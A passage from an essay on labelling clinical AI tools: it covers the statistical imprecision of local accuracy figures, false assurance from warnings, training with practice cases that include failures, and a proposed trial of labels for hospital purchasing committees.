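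Local figures account for differences between hospitals, but small samples make them imprecise. Suppose a hospital checks 50 patients without the disease and finds that the algorithm correctly leaves 45 unflagged. The estimated specificity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. For the doctor who started with a 30% estimate of disease, and with sensitivity held at 80%, the chance of disease after a flag could then range from 62% to 89%. A hospital that prints only the 90% on its label would give doctors a false sense of precision.

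### False assurance

A label may also make people trust a product simply because it has one. One of Hussain's interviewees said of the warning about the training data, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." Another considered it "a disclaimer and not a big deal" because the model had performed well overall, so the good external validation result shown in the same step outweighed the warning about this patient. Only six physicians gave interviews, so these remarks can't show how common such reactions are.

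This objection is the hardest to answer with better wording, because the reassuring figure was true. Designers could show the patient-specific warning first and the average only on request, but the studies above did not compare the two orders. Error rates may also reassure clinicians about their own liability, since mock jurors who learned an AI's error rate were more lenient towards the radiologist.

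Practice cases might work better than a printed warning. Both groups whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed suggested practice sessions, and the experts thought that these would also reveal ways of misusing a model. A few cases aren't enough to measure an algorithm's accuracy, but they can show its typical mistakes. A radiologist who has seen the software mark three harmless widenings as aneurysms knows what to check next time. The choice of cases matters, because Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions and then followed many wrong ones. The practice cases should therefore include failures, and trainees should be told that failures are more common in these cases than on the ward.

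### Labels for committees

Most of these objections apply less to a purchasing committee. Its members have scheduled time to read, they care about averages because they are choosing for all the hospital's patients, and they can ask the vendor for missing information. The AMA intends its guide partly for this purpose, as a common framework for clinicians, IT staff and procurement teams. The committee's label could be long and technical, while the clinician's could list only the intended patients, the main known failures and the local predictive value.

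Researchers seem not to have tested whether labels improve purchasing decisions. They could give hospital committees files on several products, one of which had failed external validation, add a standard label to each file for a random half of the committees, and compare how often the two groups rejected the failed product. If 50% of committees rejected it without labels, the trial would need about 93 committees in each group to detect a rise to 70% with 80% power. Few researchers could recruit 186 hospital committees. They could more easily test individual committee members, but would then miss the discussion in which a statistician might explain the figures to everyone else.
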